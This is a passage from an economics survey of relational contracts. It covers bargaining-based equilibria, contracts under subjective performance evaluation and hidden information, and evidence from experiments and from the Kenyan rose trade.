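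They had proposed an alternative, contractual equilibrium, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (2013). In the simplified version of their 2023 article, with a worker and a firm, each period goes as follows:

1. Chance selects one party to make a proposal. Each party's probability of being selected is its bargaining weight.
2. The proposer suggests a payment and a plan for the future. If the other party accepts and the plan is credible, they carry it out. A plan is credible if they would already follow it after some other history, or if it is the best available under these same rules.
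3. If the other party refuses, no money changes hands in that period. The two fall back on what their last agreement prescribed for a disagreement.
4. The worker chooses how much effort to make, and the next period begins with new talks.

The fallback in step 3 may depend on how the worker behaved in earlier periods, but not on who made the proposal, what it was or who turned it down, so the plan cannot reward a party for refusing a reasonable offer.

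The proposer offers the other party just enough to accept and keeps the whole gain from agreeing. Before the parties know who will propose, each therefore expects its disagreement payoff plus a share of that gain equal to its bargaining weight.

In Miller and Watson's main example, effort e costs the worker e² and is worth e + e² to the firm, so their joint gain is e. Both outside options are zero. The worker's bargaining weight is π.

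Suppose the worker made the agreed effort in the last period. If the talks now fail, the worker does nothing in this period and goes into the next round of talks in the same strong position. A disagreement therefore only delays cooperation by one period, and reaching agreement gains the two an average of (1−δ)e. The worker's average payoff v satisfies

v = δv + π(1−δ)e,

so v = πe. The worker gets a share π of everything they earn.

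Now suppose the worker shirked in the last period. If the talks fail, the worker must make the full effort this period without any new payment, and then returns to the strong position in the next. A worker who refuses faces the same situation again. The work gets done whether or not they agree, so the worker has nothing to bargain with and gets an average payoff of 0.

A worker who shirks saves e² once and loses πe on average in later periods. Effort is therefore sustainable if

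(1−δ)e² ≤ δπe,

and the highest sustainable effort is πδ/(1−δ). In the best subgame-perfect equilibrium it is δ/(1−δ), whatever the bargaining weights. At δ = 0.6 the formulas give the following payoffs per period once the worker has started to perform as agreed:

| Worker's bargaining weight | Effort, equal to joint payoff | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
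| 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bargaining power therefore determines the size of the surplus as well as its division. A powerful firm cannot credibly promise a large reward, because it would bargain the reward down once the worker had made the effort. In this example the firm gets the most when it has half the bargaining power and nothing when it has all of it.

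Under these rules, the threat of exit can't support the contract by itself. Miller and Watson show that if every failure to agree automatically sent both parties to their outside options for the period, the worker would make no effort. A worker who had shirked would enter the talks in the same position as one who had worked, and would get the same pay. Effort is possible only because what the parties do after a disagreement depends on what the worker did before it.

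Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020), in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, also argue that permanent punishments are not credible when the parties can renegotiate and both have bargaining power. They then let a court enforce part of the fallback. In one example, a manager pays for monitoring of a worker's effort. The best written contract provides for light monitoring in the current period and intense monitoring in all later ones. At the start of every period the two renegotiate and return to light monitoring, so intense monitoring never happens. It still strengthens the worker's incentives by changing what each party could expect if the talks failed. Watson and colleagues compare this to organisations that have strict written rules on attendance but apply them flexibly.

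The parties don't have to negotiate in every period. Miller and Watson note that the firm can pay the worker, at the end of each period, what the worker would otherwise obtain in the next negotiation. The parties then negotiate only if the firm doesn't make that payment.

Contractual equilibrium gives a single prediction, whereas subgame perfection gives a range, but the prediction depends on bargaining weights that the modeller has to supply. It also depends on the demanding assumption that a worker who has shirked and then failed to reach a new agreement will be willing to work for a period without new pay, expecting better treatment later.

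### A partner who can make itself vulnerable

Bargaining power matters even more when a party can give it away. Kranz gives an example in *Analyzing Relational Contracts with R*, a post on the blog Economics and R. In every period, two partners each choose an effort from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An effort of e is worth e to the other partner and costs the partner who makes it e²/2. They can pay each other, and δ is 0.3. Before they start, the first partner decides whether to become permanently vulnerable. If it does, the second partner can reduce the first partner's payoff by 1 in any period at no cost to itself, for instance by misusing a trade secret.

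Without vulnerability, the worst that can happen to either partner is a payoff of 0. The pooled condition for an effort of e by both is

0.7 × e² ≤ 0.3 × (2e − e²),

which allows an effort of 0.6 and a joint payoff of 0.84. With vulnerability, the first partner's payoff can fall to −1, so the partners have 1 more to lose:

0.7 × e² ≤ 0.3 × (2e − e² + 1).

They can now sustain an effort of 0.9, and their joint payoff rises to 0.99.

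In every efficient subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first partner therefore makes itself vulnerable. This is safe because, under the plan, the second partner may use the weapon only after a breach. If the second partner demands extra money under threat of harm, the first can ignore the demand.

Kranz finds this implausible. Suppose the partners later negotiate afresh, with equal bargaining power and their worst equilibrium payoffs as the fallback. If neither is vulnerable, they split a total of 0.84 and each gets 0.42. If the first is vulnerable, the total is 0.99, but the fallback is −1 for the first partner and 0 for the second. Agreement therefore gains them 1.99, which they split equally, so the first partner ends up with −0.005 and the second with 0.995. A partner who expects such talks would rather avoid becoming vulnerable, even though this makes the total smaller.

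Renegotiation-proofness does not remove the problem. Goldlücke and Kranz (2022) argue in *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Hold-up* that the usual tests rule out only plans that both parties would want to change. The tests do not account for one party using a stronger position to demand a larger share of the same total.

Goldlücke and Kranz propose repeated negotiation equilibrium instead. In each period, the parties negotiate afresh with a fixed probability ρ. When they do, past conduct no longer matters, and they divide the surplus according to their present bargaining positions. Between negotiations, they keep to their agreement as in an ordinary relational contract. When ρ = 0, this gives the best subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the example, the first partner still makes itself vulnerable if ρ is 0.1 but not if it is 0.5. Kranz adjusts δ so that the partners can sustain the same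 efforts in both cases.

Contractual equilibrium and repeated negotiation equilibrium both take future bargaining power into account, which the best subgame-perfect equilibrium does not. The two differ in what happens when talks fail. In Miller and Watson's contractual equilibrium, the fallback can depend on past conduct, which gives the worker in their example a reason to make an effort. In Goldlücke and Kranz's repeated negotiation equilibrium, the fallback depends only on present circumstances, and incentives come from the periods in which nobody reopens the agreement.

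The same idea can be used to quantify the hold-up problem in the earlier example, where a seller can spend 70 to make trade with a buyer worth 100. If they trade one period after the investment and δ is 0.9, Kranz calculates that the seller invests only if the probability of new negotiations is below about 7.4 per cent per period. At that probability, the buyer can secure about 20 by refusing to trade until there are new negotiations, so even a plan that favours the seller can give it no more than about 80. New negotiations before trade would give the seller only 50, so its expected payoff is about 78. Discounted to the time of the investment, that is worth 70, which equals the seller's cost.

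When both partners can increase their vulnerability over time, the best subgame-perfect equilibrium has them go straight to the maximum, which is 0.5 in Kranz's example. But if there is a 70 per cent chance of new negotiations in each period, each partner begins with a step of 0.05, because neither wants to be much more exposed than the other when the next negotiation comes.

A repeated negotiation equilibrium does not always exist in games that change over time. Goldlücke and Kranz give an example in which the players can cooperate today only if they expect that future negotiations won't lead to cooperation. That expectation can't be right, because the players would reach the same agreement in any future negotiation under the same circumstances.

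In a relationship that stays the same, an equilibrium always exists, and the possibility of new negotiations has the same effect on what the parties can sustain as lowering the discount factor from δ to δ(1−ρ), where ρ is the chance of new negotiations in each period. The buyer and supplier need δ(1−ρ) to be at least 1/2, so at δ = 0.6 they can sustain good work as long as ρ is no more than 1/6.

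## Designing contracts when performance is hard to observe

When both parties can see the results and can pay each other freely, a bad component only needs to lead to a lower payment. But if only the buyer can judge the work, the relationship may end under the best contract even though nobody has cheated.

In the earlier supply game, good work costs the supplier 4 and produces a surplus of 4 per period. Suppose the buyer now tests each component in its own laboratory, and the supplier never sees the results. Good work fails the test one time in ten, and poor work always fails.

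If the buyer promises a bonus for every component that passes, it saves money by reporting a failure. The supplier cannot contradict the report, so the buyer would report a failure every time. Fines for bad work create the same incentive. To keep the buyer honest, the contract must ensure that it gains nothing by reporting bad work instead of good. But the supplier must be worse off after a bad report, or it would have no reason to work. Since the buyer cannot receive what the supplier loses, a bad report must reduce their combined payoff.

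Good work lowers the chance of a failed test by 0.9, from 1 to 0.1. To make a cost of 4 worthwhile, a bad report must therefore cost the supplier at least 4/0.9 = 4.44. One good component in ten fails, so the average joint loss is 0.44 per period, or 11 per cent of the surplus. In general, the loss per period is

c × f/(g − f),

where c is the cost of good work, f is the chance that good work fails the test and g is the chance that poor work does.

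### Separation as the price of honesty

Levin's 2003 paper used the parties' loss of the relationship as the punishment. *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation* (Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman, 2022) describes a solution in which the relationship ends with some probability whenever the buyer withholds the bonus, and the buyer is exactly indifferent between paying and not paying.

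The simplest case has no bonus. Let δ be 0.9 and let the buyer pay a fixed 9 per period. The buyer then gets 1 per period whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to lie. The supplier gets the whole surplus of 4. If the test never made mistakes, the relationship would be worth 4/(1−0.9) = 40 more to the supplier than its outside option.

Suppose first that the parties separate after every bad report. The relationship then survives each period with a probability of 0.9, and its value V satisfies

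V = 4 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V,

which gives V = 21.1. The errors destroy almost half the value. A bad report costs the supplier 0.9 × 21.1 = 18.9, more than four times what is needed to motivate it.

The parties do better if they hold a public lottery after each bad report and separate with a probability of k. The value is then

V = 4 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1k) × V,

and the threat is just strong enough when

0.9 × k × 0.9 × V = 4.

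Solving the two equations gives k = 0.139 and V = 35.6. The relationship now lasts 72 periods on average, compared with ten if every bad report ends it.

The parties can also share the surplus. If they split it evenly, each has future gains worth 16 from the next period on. The buyer pays a bonus of 2.22 after a good report. After a bad report, it keeps the 2.22 but has a 0.139 chance of losing its future gains, an expected loss of 2.22, so it still gains nothing by lying. The supplier loses 4.44 in expectation after a bad report, half from the missed bonus and half from the possible loss of future gains.

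In this equilibrium the supplier always works, so both parties know that every failed test is a mistake. They separate anyway, because the supplier would stop working if they ignored failed tests. When they renegotiated after a breach, they could keep the whole surplus by giving it to the injured party. That would not work here, because giving the buyer better terms after a bad report would reward it for making one.

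The exit rule still limits how much the parties can put at stake, because the most they can lose after a bad report is what they would gain by staying together. Even if every bad report ended the relationship, they would need a discount factor δ of at least 5/9, compared with 10/19 if both could see the test results. Above 5/9, more patience does not reduce the average loss of 0.44 per period as long as the buyer reports every period, because separation becomes less likely but the parties lose more when it happens.

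### Burning money and picking fights

In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, MacLeod (2003) studied the same problem without a repeated game. A firm could commit to a fixed cost and give the worker less after a bad evaluation, with the difference going to nobody. In the supply example, the supplier would receive 4.44 less after a bad report and the buyer would save nothing. The average loss is again 0.44. Lang (2023) credits Malcomson (1984) and Carmichael (1989) with noticing that subjective evaluations require payments to a third party.

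MacLeod and Malcomson interpret the waste in this model as conflict. Firms rarely burn money, but workers who feel cheated can cause trouble. A worker who can do so after an unfair evaluation gives the firm a reason to be fair. Some conflict must actually occur, because the two sides will sometimes disagree about how good the work was.

Unlike Levin, MacLeod allows the worker to dislike risk. The best contract then makes fewer distinctions in pay than it would if a court could verify performance. It uses bonuses instead of the threat of dismissal, so neither high fixed wages nor a right to dismiss is essential. The parties need some way to lose value after a bad evaluation, but it doesn't have to be separation.

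The size of the loss depends on the kind of work. MacLeod distinguishes "normal" goods, which seldom fail, from "innovative" goods, which seldom succeed. The components above are normal goods. Research that succeeds one time in ten if the researcher works, and never otherwise, is an innovative good, and its failure is weak evidence of shirking. With a cost of 4 and a private report every period, the formula gives a loss of 4 × 0.9/0.1 = 36 per period, nine times the surplus.

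If both sides can see a success, they can use a bonus of 40 per success without waste, provided the firm values the relationship enough to pay it. MacLeod and Malcomson accordingly report that a fixed price with a penalty for failure suits normal goods, and a bonus for success suits innovative goods.

### Why rarer reviews can help

In the laboratory example, the buyer can reduce the loss by reporting less often. If δ is 0.95, the relationship would be worth 80 without errors, but it is worth 71.1 with a report every period.

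Suppose instead that the buyer reports once every two periods, and that the relationship is at risk only if both components failed. A supplier who works in both periods faces this with a probability of 1 per cent. If it shirks once, the probability rises to 10 per cent, and if it shirks twice, to 100 per cent. The hardest deviation to deter is shirking in the first period only, because the punishment is then furthest away. Deterring it takes a loss L such that

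0.95 × 0.09 × L = 4,

or L = 46.8. The parties can impose this by separating about 65 per cent of the time after two failures. The expected loss at each review is 0.47, hardly more than before, but there are half as many reviews. The relationship is worth 75.4.

The buyer must keep the first result to itself. If the supplier learned that its first component had passed, it would be safe whatever happened next, so it would shirk in the second period. If the supplier doesn't know the first result, the same threat can motivate it in both periods.

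This kind of review works only if the parties are more patient. At δ = 0.9, the two-period version would need a loss of 49, but the relationship can be worth no more than 36 from the next period on. Three-period reviews fail even at δ = 0.95, since they would need a loss of 492. Fuchs (2007), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, proves that longer intervals are preferable but harder to implement. As the parties become very patient, they can lengthen the intervals and get arbitrarily close to the full surplus, which they can never do with reports in every period.

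The idea that a delay can help goes back to *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991), which distinguished three changes that economists had treated as interchangeable: a lower interest rate, a shorter time between decisions, and a shorter delay before the players receive accumulated information. If everyone sees everything, all three make the future matter more. With imperfect information, a lower interest rate helps cooperation, but faster decisions or faster news can damage it, because players who receive news more often have more occasions to act on it and each piece of news is less reliable.

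Fuchs (2005), a draft, does not limit contracts to fixed intervals. The parties can do as well as under any other contract with one in which the supplier always works, receives a constant payment and hears nothing about its performance until the buyer dismisses it. The buyer's decision can depend on the whole record of results, so the best dismissal rule is hard to calculate. The standard method for finding equilibria doesn't work because the parties' records are private, and Fuchs could describe the rule only in part.

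*A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts* (2018) derives a simpler contract by restricting which equilibria are allowed. The worker gets a fixed wage above the outside option, and the firm issues pass-or-fail reports, each based only on performance since the previous report. The only incentive is the risk of dismissal after a failing report.

### Can the parties avoid the waste?

A buyer with two suppliers can hold a contest, promising a single prize to the supplier whose component looks better and tossing a coin if they look equally good. The buyer has to pay the prize either way, so it saves nothing by lying about quality. If both suppliers work, each wins half the time. If one shirks, it wins only when the other's component also fails and it wins the toss, which happens 5 per cent of the time. Working therefore raises the chance of winning by 0.45, and a prize of 4/0.45 = 8.89 is enough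 to motivate both. Fuchs discusses such tournaments as a way to provide incentives without destroying anything. If the buyer pays no prize at all, both suppliers can see the breach, and the ordinary threat of separation applies.

Bhaskar and colleagues object to these single-supplier contracts for a different reason, which is that the buyer must be exactly indifferent between giving a good report and a bad one. Suppose the buyer learns privately that the next component will be worth 10.01 to it instead of 10. It would then strictly prefer to keep the supplier, whatever the test showed, while at 9.99 it would prefer to end the relationship. Its report would depend on this tiny difference rather than on the supplier's work, so the supplier would have no reason to work. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that when such small private shocks exist, no equilibrium has the supplier working for certain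 in every period.

One remedy is to have both sides report at the end of each period. The supplier announces whether it worked or shirked, and the buyer simultaneously announces the test result it saw. The relationship is more likely to end if the announcements do not match. The supplier must sometimes shirk at random, because if it always worked, the buyer could match its announcement without looking at the test result. When the supplier sometimes shirks, a good result makes it more likely that the supplier worked and will say so, so the buyer does strictly better by telling the truth. If the test is fairly accurate and the parties are patient enough, the supplier can work almost all the time and the waste is close to zero.

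The model requires workers to shirk with exactly the right frequency and then admit it. This is a lot to expect in practice, even though many firms do ask employees to evaluate themselves, as Bhaskar and colleagues note.

### A hidden outside option

So far, both parties have known what each would get by leaving. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studies what happens when one party does not know what the other would get. For example, workers may not know whether their employer plans to close the factory and start again elsewhere.

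In the supply game at δ = 0.6, suppose the buyer's outside option is either 1 or 2 and only the buyer knows which. The buyer has all the bargaining power, so the total payment is 5 and the supplier gains nothing from continuing. The buyer will honour a bonus of up to 6 if the outside option is 1, as before, but only up to 4.5 if it is 2, because the buyer then gains 1 less per period from continuing.

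Now an urgent job comes up that costs the supplier 5. A committed buyer, with the outside option of 1, could offer a bonus of 6 and would pay it. The other buyer would also make that offer, but would take the work and keep the money, so the supplier can't tell from the offer which buyer it faces. It accepts only if it thinks the chance of a committed buyer is at least 5/6, because the expected bonus must cover its cost. If the supplier is less confident, the buyer has to stick to jobs for which a bonus of 4.5 is enough.

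Halac finds the same two patterns in the full model. Either both kinds of buyer offer weak incentives, or both offer strong ones and the less committed buyer eventually defaults. Incentives may strengthen over time as the worker becomes more confident, but the risk of a break-up can grow too. Halac mentions that First Boston and Goldman Sachs unexpectedly cut discretionary bonuses at the end of the year.

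The temptation reverses if the supplier makes the offers, because the buyer now wants to look less committed to pay less. If we ignore the supplier's temptation to do poor work, the supplier could charge a total of 9 to a buyer whose outside option is 1, but only 8 to a buyer whose outside option is 2. If refusing 9 convinces the supplier that the outside option is 2, the committed buyer, whose outside option is really 1, should refuse, since it gives up nothing today and saves 1 in every later period.

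The committed buyer would accept, and so reveal itself, only if the supplier charged no more than 7.5 in the first period before raising the price to 9. But at 7.5 the other buyer would also accept, gain 2.5 for one period and then leave. The supplier cannot tell them apart this way and may have to charge both 8. Halac shows that in this case the two kinds of buyer can be separated only if the future counts for little, and that the one with the better outside option then refuses the first offer.

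The exit rule still determines the largest promise that each kind of buyer would keep, but the supplier can no longer use it to tell which promises to believe. Halac also distinguishes default from hard bargaining. After a default, the relationship ends with some probability, and Halac shows that this assumption excludes nothing useful. After a refused offer, the parties carry on, because Halac does not regard tough bargaining as a credible reason to leave.

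### A hidden cost of paying

A buyer who is committed to the relationship may still have a good reason not to pay this month. Suppose the buyer owes a bonus of 2. Paying normally costs it 2, but in a cash crisis that money is worth 6 to it elsewhere. The supplier cannot see whether the buyer is in a crisis.

Insisting on the bonus in a crisis would be wasteful, but if the supplier accepted every excuse, the buyer would always claim a crisis to avoid paying. Missing a payment must therefore lead to a later loss for the buyer. If the present value of that loss is between 2 and 6, the buyer will pay the bonus in ordinary times and skip it in a crisis. The supplier can impose such a loss by working less hard for a while.

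Li and Matouschek (2013), in *Managing conflicts in relational contracts*, model a manager who has private information about the cost of paying a worker. The best contract produces recurring conflicts. Effort and expected profits decline gradually during a conflict and recover at once when it ends. The manager responds with a mix of informal promises and formal commitments that changes as the conflict goes on. A manager who is short of cash is less able to make such promises, but the worker may then respond to a conflict with more effort instead of less.

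Separation would be too harsh a punishment for a buyer who is usually telling the truth. The parties can manage the conflict without separating, although the outside option still limits how bad the relationship can get before someone leaves.

### A hidden cost of working

The supplier may also have private information, such as its costs. If these vary independently across periods, the supplier would do better work under an efficient contract when its costs are low. That requires higher pay for better work, but the future surplus limits how much pay can differ. When this limit prevents efficient performance, Levin's 2003 results, which assume a well-behaved distribution of costs, imply that the supplier should deliver the same quality either at all cost levels or at all the lower ones. MacLeod and Malcomson report a similar result for changes in the buyer's circumstances that the supplier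 cannot see. Payment and performance tend not to respond to these changes, which might help explain why prices between firms often stay the same for long periods.

A permanent difference in costs is harder to handle, because whatever the supplier reveals today affects every later period. Malcomson proved in 2016 that when a supplier's costs could lie anywhere in a range, no equilibrium fully reveals them if the parties cannot sustain efficient performance and if they always do as well as they can given what they know about each other.

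Suppose, for example, that one supplier's costs are 1.00 per unit of work, another's are 1.01, and δ is 0.6. Once the buyer knows a supplier's costs, it asks for as much work as that supplier is willing to do, so the supplier gains nothing from future periods. Suppose the higher-cost supplier is willing to do 4 units. The lower-cost supplier could pose as the higher-cost one and gain 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 in every later period, worth 0.06 today. It will reveal its costs only if it gets at least 0.06 more for doing so.

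The high-cost supplier could also collect the extra 0.06 by posing as the low-cost supplier, doing the harder job once and then leaving. Each additional unit of work costs it only 0.01 more than it would cost the low-cost supplier, so the job that proves low costs must be at least 6 units larger than the other job to deter posing. If the cost difference were 0.001 per unit, the gain from posing would also be a tenth as large, and the jobs would still have to differ by at least 6 units.

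When suppliers' costs vary continuously, the buyer can at best sort suppliers into a few groups. Separating them all would require each supplier to do a much larger job than the one closest to it in cost, which is impossible. In Malcomson's later numerical examples, there were usually fewer than about six groups, and when the range of costs was narrow, the buyer could not separate suppliers at all.

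For each group, the exit rule works as before, since what a supplier would get by leaving determines how much work the buyer can ask of it. The rule does not determine how many groups there should be or where to draw the lines between them.

In an earlier model, published in 1988, MacLeod and Malcomson treat such groups as the ranks of a firm. Everyone starts at the bottom, and pay and required performance rise with each rank. Winning promotion takes better work than keeping one's position, so people work hardest while they are moving up. They stop at the highest rank whose standard they are willing to meet, and the firm learns only the range in which their costs lie.

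Sorting may be easier when the groups do different jobs. Toyota gave some subcontractors finished drawings and let others submit their own designs for approval. MacLeod and Malcomson suggest that a buyer could pay enough extra for design work to make a low-cost supplier want to reveal its costs. The buyer would have a reason to keep the promise because it gains by giving design work to the suppliers who do it best. MacLeod and Malcomson add that economists have yet to work out what this implies for relational contracts.

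## Comparing the predictions with experiments and trade data

The exit rule leads to testable predictions. Cooperation should be more common when a relationship is worth more to the parties or when their outside options are worse. After a breach, the parties should separate.

Separation after a breach is the hardest of these predictions to observe. If the threat of separation works and everyone can see what the others do, nobody cheats, so nobody has to carry out the threat. A breach without a separation would not refute the theory, since the parties can punish the cheat by continuing on terms that are worse for the cheat.

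Experiments are useful for testing the predictions because the experimenter sets the payoffs and participants do cheat. Field data show how businesses behave with real money at stake, but researchers have to infer what a relationship is worth and often cannot observe breaches.

### How sure of the other player must one be?

Experimenters simulate a discount factor by ending the game at random, so an 80 per cent chance of another round represents a δ of 0.8.

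Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed experiments of this kind in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018). Macchiavello and Morjaria conclude from this literature, in *Relational Contracts* (2023), that people cooperate more when the discount factor is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but that they cooperate much less than the theory predicts.

One possible reason is that the usual threshold doesn't depend on what a player gets by cooperating while the other defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 1/3 whether that payoff is 0 or −2, although a player who trusts the wrong person does worse at −2.

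Suppose a player thinks the other will either follow the grim trigger strategy or always defect. The table shows how likely the grim trigger must be before the player should follow it too.

| δ | Lone cooperator gets 0 | Lone cooperator gets −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 30% |

At the usual threshold, a player will cooperate only if certain that the other player will too. *At-Will Relationships* (Wilson and Wu, 2016) reports that Dal Bó and Fréchette found that a measure of this kind predicts long-run cooperation, and that three simple strategies account for most play: always defecting, the grim trigger and tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

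Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived a higher threshold that does depend on the lone cooperator's payoff. In this example, the required confidence falls to 50 per cent at that threshold, which is δ = 1/2 if a lone cooperator gets 0 and δ = 2/3 if it gets −2. In their experiments, when a change in payoffs moved the two thresholds differently, cooperation changed in line with the higher one.

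The supply game has the same problem. With a total payment of 7 and a bonus of 2, good work is self-enforcing at δ = 0.5 only if the supplier is certain that the buyer will pay the bonus. At δ = 0.6, the supplier must still be at least 80 per cent sure, because good work costs 4 and the bonus and future gains are together worth 5 if the buyer is honest and nothing otherwise.

Brandts and MacLeod (1995) advised subjects on which equilibrium to play, but in complex games the subjects often departed from this advice, even when the recommended equilibrium was subgame perfect.

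### A partnership with a way out

Wilson and Wu directly tested the option to leave, with 291 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, two partners shared 5 dollars if their project succeeded and 2 dollars if it failed. Each partner privately chose whether to make an effort, which cost 1 dollar. The project succeeded 98 per cent of the time if both made an effort, 50 per cent if one did and 10 per cent if neither did.

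On average, each partner earned $1.47 a round if both worked and $1.15 if both shirked. If only one worked, the shirker averaged $1.75 and the worker $0.75. The chance of being paid for another round was 80 per cent.

In most sessions either partner could end the relationship, and both then received a fixed sum per round. This sum, the outside option, varied between sessions. If it was below $1.15, nobody should have left, because staying and shirking paid more on average. Above $1.15, leaving became the credible punishment.

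The theory also predicts that cooperation should collapse when the outside option is $1.35. Suppose both partners work until the project fails and then leave. With an outside option of $1.25, a partner who follows this plan averages $1.45 and one who shirks once averages $1.43, so neither gains by shirking. At $1.35, shirking once earns slightly more than following the plan, $1.47 against $1.46. Wilson and Wu show that no other equilibrium plan does better at $1.35, and that at least one partner should leave in the first round.

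| Outside option | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation while together | Relationships intact, rounds 2–5 | Cooperation in round 5, counting ended relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | 49% | 42% | 100% | 36% |
| $0.75 | 63% | 58% | 97% | 51% |
| $0.85 | 63% | 55% | 98% | 49% |
| $0.95 | 83% | 74% | 94% | 63% |
| $1.05 | 63% | 58% | 75% | 37% |
| $1.15 | 51% | 53% | 79% | 37% |
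| $1.25 | 60% | 59% | 76% | 37% |
| $1.35 | 53% | 52% | 74% | 31% |

Among partners who were still together, the size of the outside option had no significant effect on cooperation. Even with an outside option of $1.35, about half of them cooperated. But better outside options led more partners to separate, so fewer were cooperating by the fifth round. Five of the eight rows come from a single session each, so small differences between rows mean little.

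People started leaving in large numbers when the outside option passed $1.00, not $1.15. Wilson and Wu suggest that this was because people dislike risk. Someone who stays and shirks always gets at least $1.00, so leaving for less makes no sense. But a cautious person might prefer a certain $1.05 to an uncertain average of $1.15.

The experiment also shows what people do when they suspect a breach. In the later games of each session, Wilson and Wu looked at subjects who had worked and then seen the project fail. When the outside option was above $1.00, 27 per cent of them left, 25 per cent stayed and shirked, and 48 per cent kept working. Only 4 per cent left when it was below $1.00.

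Many subjects kept working after a project failed, even though their partner had probably breached the agreement by shirking. When both partners work, the project fails only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when one shirks. Even if only one partner in ten shirked, about 74 per cent of failures would involve a shirking partner.

Wilson and Wu also estimated which strategies people used. About 34 per cent of the estimated strategies included exit as a punishment when the outside option was above $1.00, compared with 5 per cent when it was below. The grim trigger, which punishes with permanent shirking, disappeared from the estimates at the higher values. People who punish therefore tend to leave when leaving pays better than a bad relationship, which supports the modelling choice behind the exit rule but not the assumption that every breach ends the relationship.

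### Who pays for the separation

In another set of sessions, the two partners received different amounts after a separation. The results below come from the last ten games of each session.

| Payoffs per round after separation | Cooperation in round 1 | Relationships intact, rounds 2–5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 for both | 57% | 70% |
| $1.25 for whoever leaves, $0.75 for the other | 9% | 1% |
| $1.25 for whoever leaves, $1.35 for the other | 48% | 76% |
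| $1.25 for the partner who worked more, $0.75 for the other | 89% | 94% |

When the partner who left first got more, participants chose to leave 89 per cent of the time in the first round. If both left at once, a coin toss decided who got the larger sum, so each averaged $1.00, less than they could have earned by staying together and shirking. Fear of being left behind may explain why so many left. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) also found that people left joint projects too often when leaving was easy, partly because they overestimated the chance that their partner would leave.

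By contrast, when participants received a small reward if their partner left them, only 9 per cent of those who had worked chose to leave after a failed project. Another 49 per cent stayed and shirked, preferring to let their partner end the relationship.

Cooperation was highest when the separation payments favoured the partner who had worked more. Leaving then hurt a partner who had cheated but not an honest one, so the threat to leave was both severe and credible. But the computer that divided the money had a complete record of who had worked in every round, whereas in MacLeod and Malcomson's model a court cannot even tell who ended the relationship.

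The freedom to leave can also lower earnings when people can find new partners. In *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships*, pairs of subjects played a game about how much stock to order before knowing demand. Those who had to stay together earned more on average than those who could switch partners.

### Markets in which people choose their partners

Wilson and Wu fixed the outside option in advance, but in a market it depends on what others will offer someone who has just left a relationship. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) let buyers and sellers find each other and trade again if they wished. When nobody enforced quality, long-term relationships formed, and buyers punished poor quality by ending them. When quality was enforceable, most trades were one-off and people did not care whom they dealt with.

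That market had ten sellers and seven buyers, so a seller who lost a buyer might not find another. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2008), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, reversed the numbers to ten buyers and seven sellers, which meant a seller could cheat and still be sure of another offer. Their experiment involved 255 students in Zurich.

The market lasted 15 periods. In each, buyers offered a binding price and asked for a quality between 1 and 10, and sellers then chose what quality to deliver. Each unit of quality was worth 10 points to the buyer, while the highest quality cost the seller 18 points in total. In control sessions, participants' identification numbers changed every period, so nobody could recognise a former partner.

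| | Ten sellers, seven buyers | Ten buyers, seven sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Trades in relationships of more than ten periods | Over a third | 10% |
| Renewed offers that sellers turned down after delivering the quality asked for | 2% | 28% |
| Average price | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Average quality | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Average quality when partners could not recognise each other | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Relationships were shorter when sellers were scarce and so had better outside options. Compared with control sessions in which relationships could not form, the chance to form them raised average quality by 3.6, from 3.3 to 6.9, when sellers were plentiful, but by only 1.8 when sellers were scarce. Average quality with relationships was still about the same in both markets, which on its own would seem to contradict the theory. Brown and colleagues suggest that higher prices made up the difference, because some sellers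 responded to a generous price with good quality even when they had nothing to gain by it.

Sellers who cared only about money had a reason not to cheat and then look for another buyer. Buyers' best offers to their current sellers were on average 14.6 points higher than their best public offers, and delivering a quality of 8 cost only 12 points. A seller who had delivered the highest quality had about a 90 per cent chance of an above-market offer from the same buyer, compared with less than 10 per cent for a seller who had delivered a quality below 5.

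Buyers expected lower quality from new sellers than from familiar ones, and sellers who had switched did deliver lower quality. MacLeod described the same suspicion among employers, and the buyers in this experiment developed it without instruction from the experimenters.

However, everyone knew the market would close after 15 periods. If all the sellers had cared only about money, and everyone had known it, quality should have been 1 throughout. Instead, it rose to about 8 and dropped to about 5 at the end. The experiment therefore shows how the threat of losing a partner works when some people are fair-minded, and is not a pure test of the model with self-interested parties and no last period.

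### What roses reveal at Valentine's Day

Kenyan growers can sell their roses at an auction in the Netherlands, where inspectors grade the flowers and payment is guaranteed. They can also sell directly to foreign buyers, which saves fees and transport costs but requires trust. The grower may send the promised flowers to the auction instead, or the buyer may claim that they arrived in poor condition and refuse to pay.

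In *The Value of Relationships* (2015), Macchiavello and Morjaria used the auction price to measure the temptation to cheat. If a grower has promised 100 boxes at 10 dollars each and the auction price is 14, the grower could gain 400 dollars by selling at the auction, and the buyer could gain 1,000 by keeping the flowers without paying. Adding the two conditions, as in the supply game, shows that if both keep their word, the future of the relationship must be worth at least 1,400 dollars to them together today, which is what the flowers would fetch at auction.

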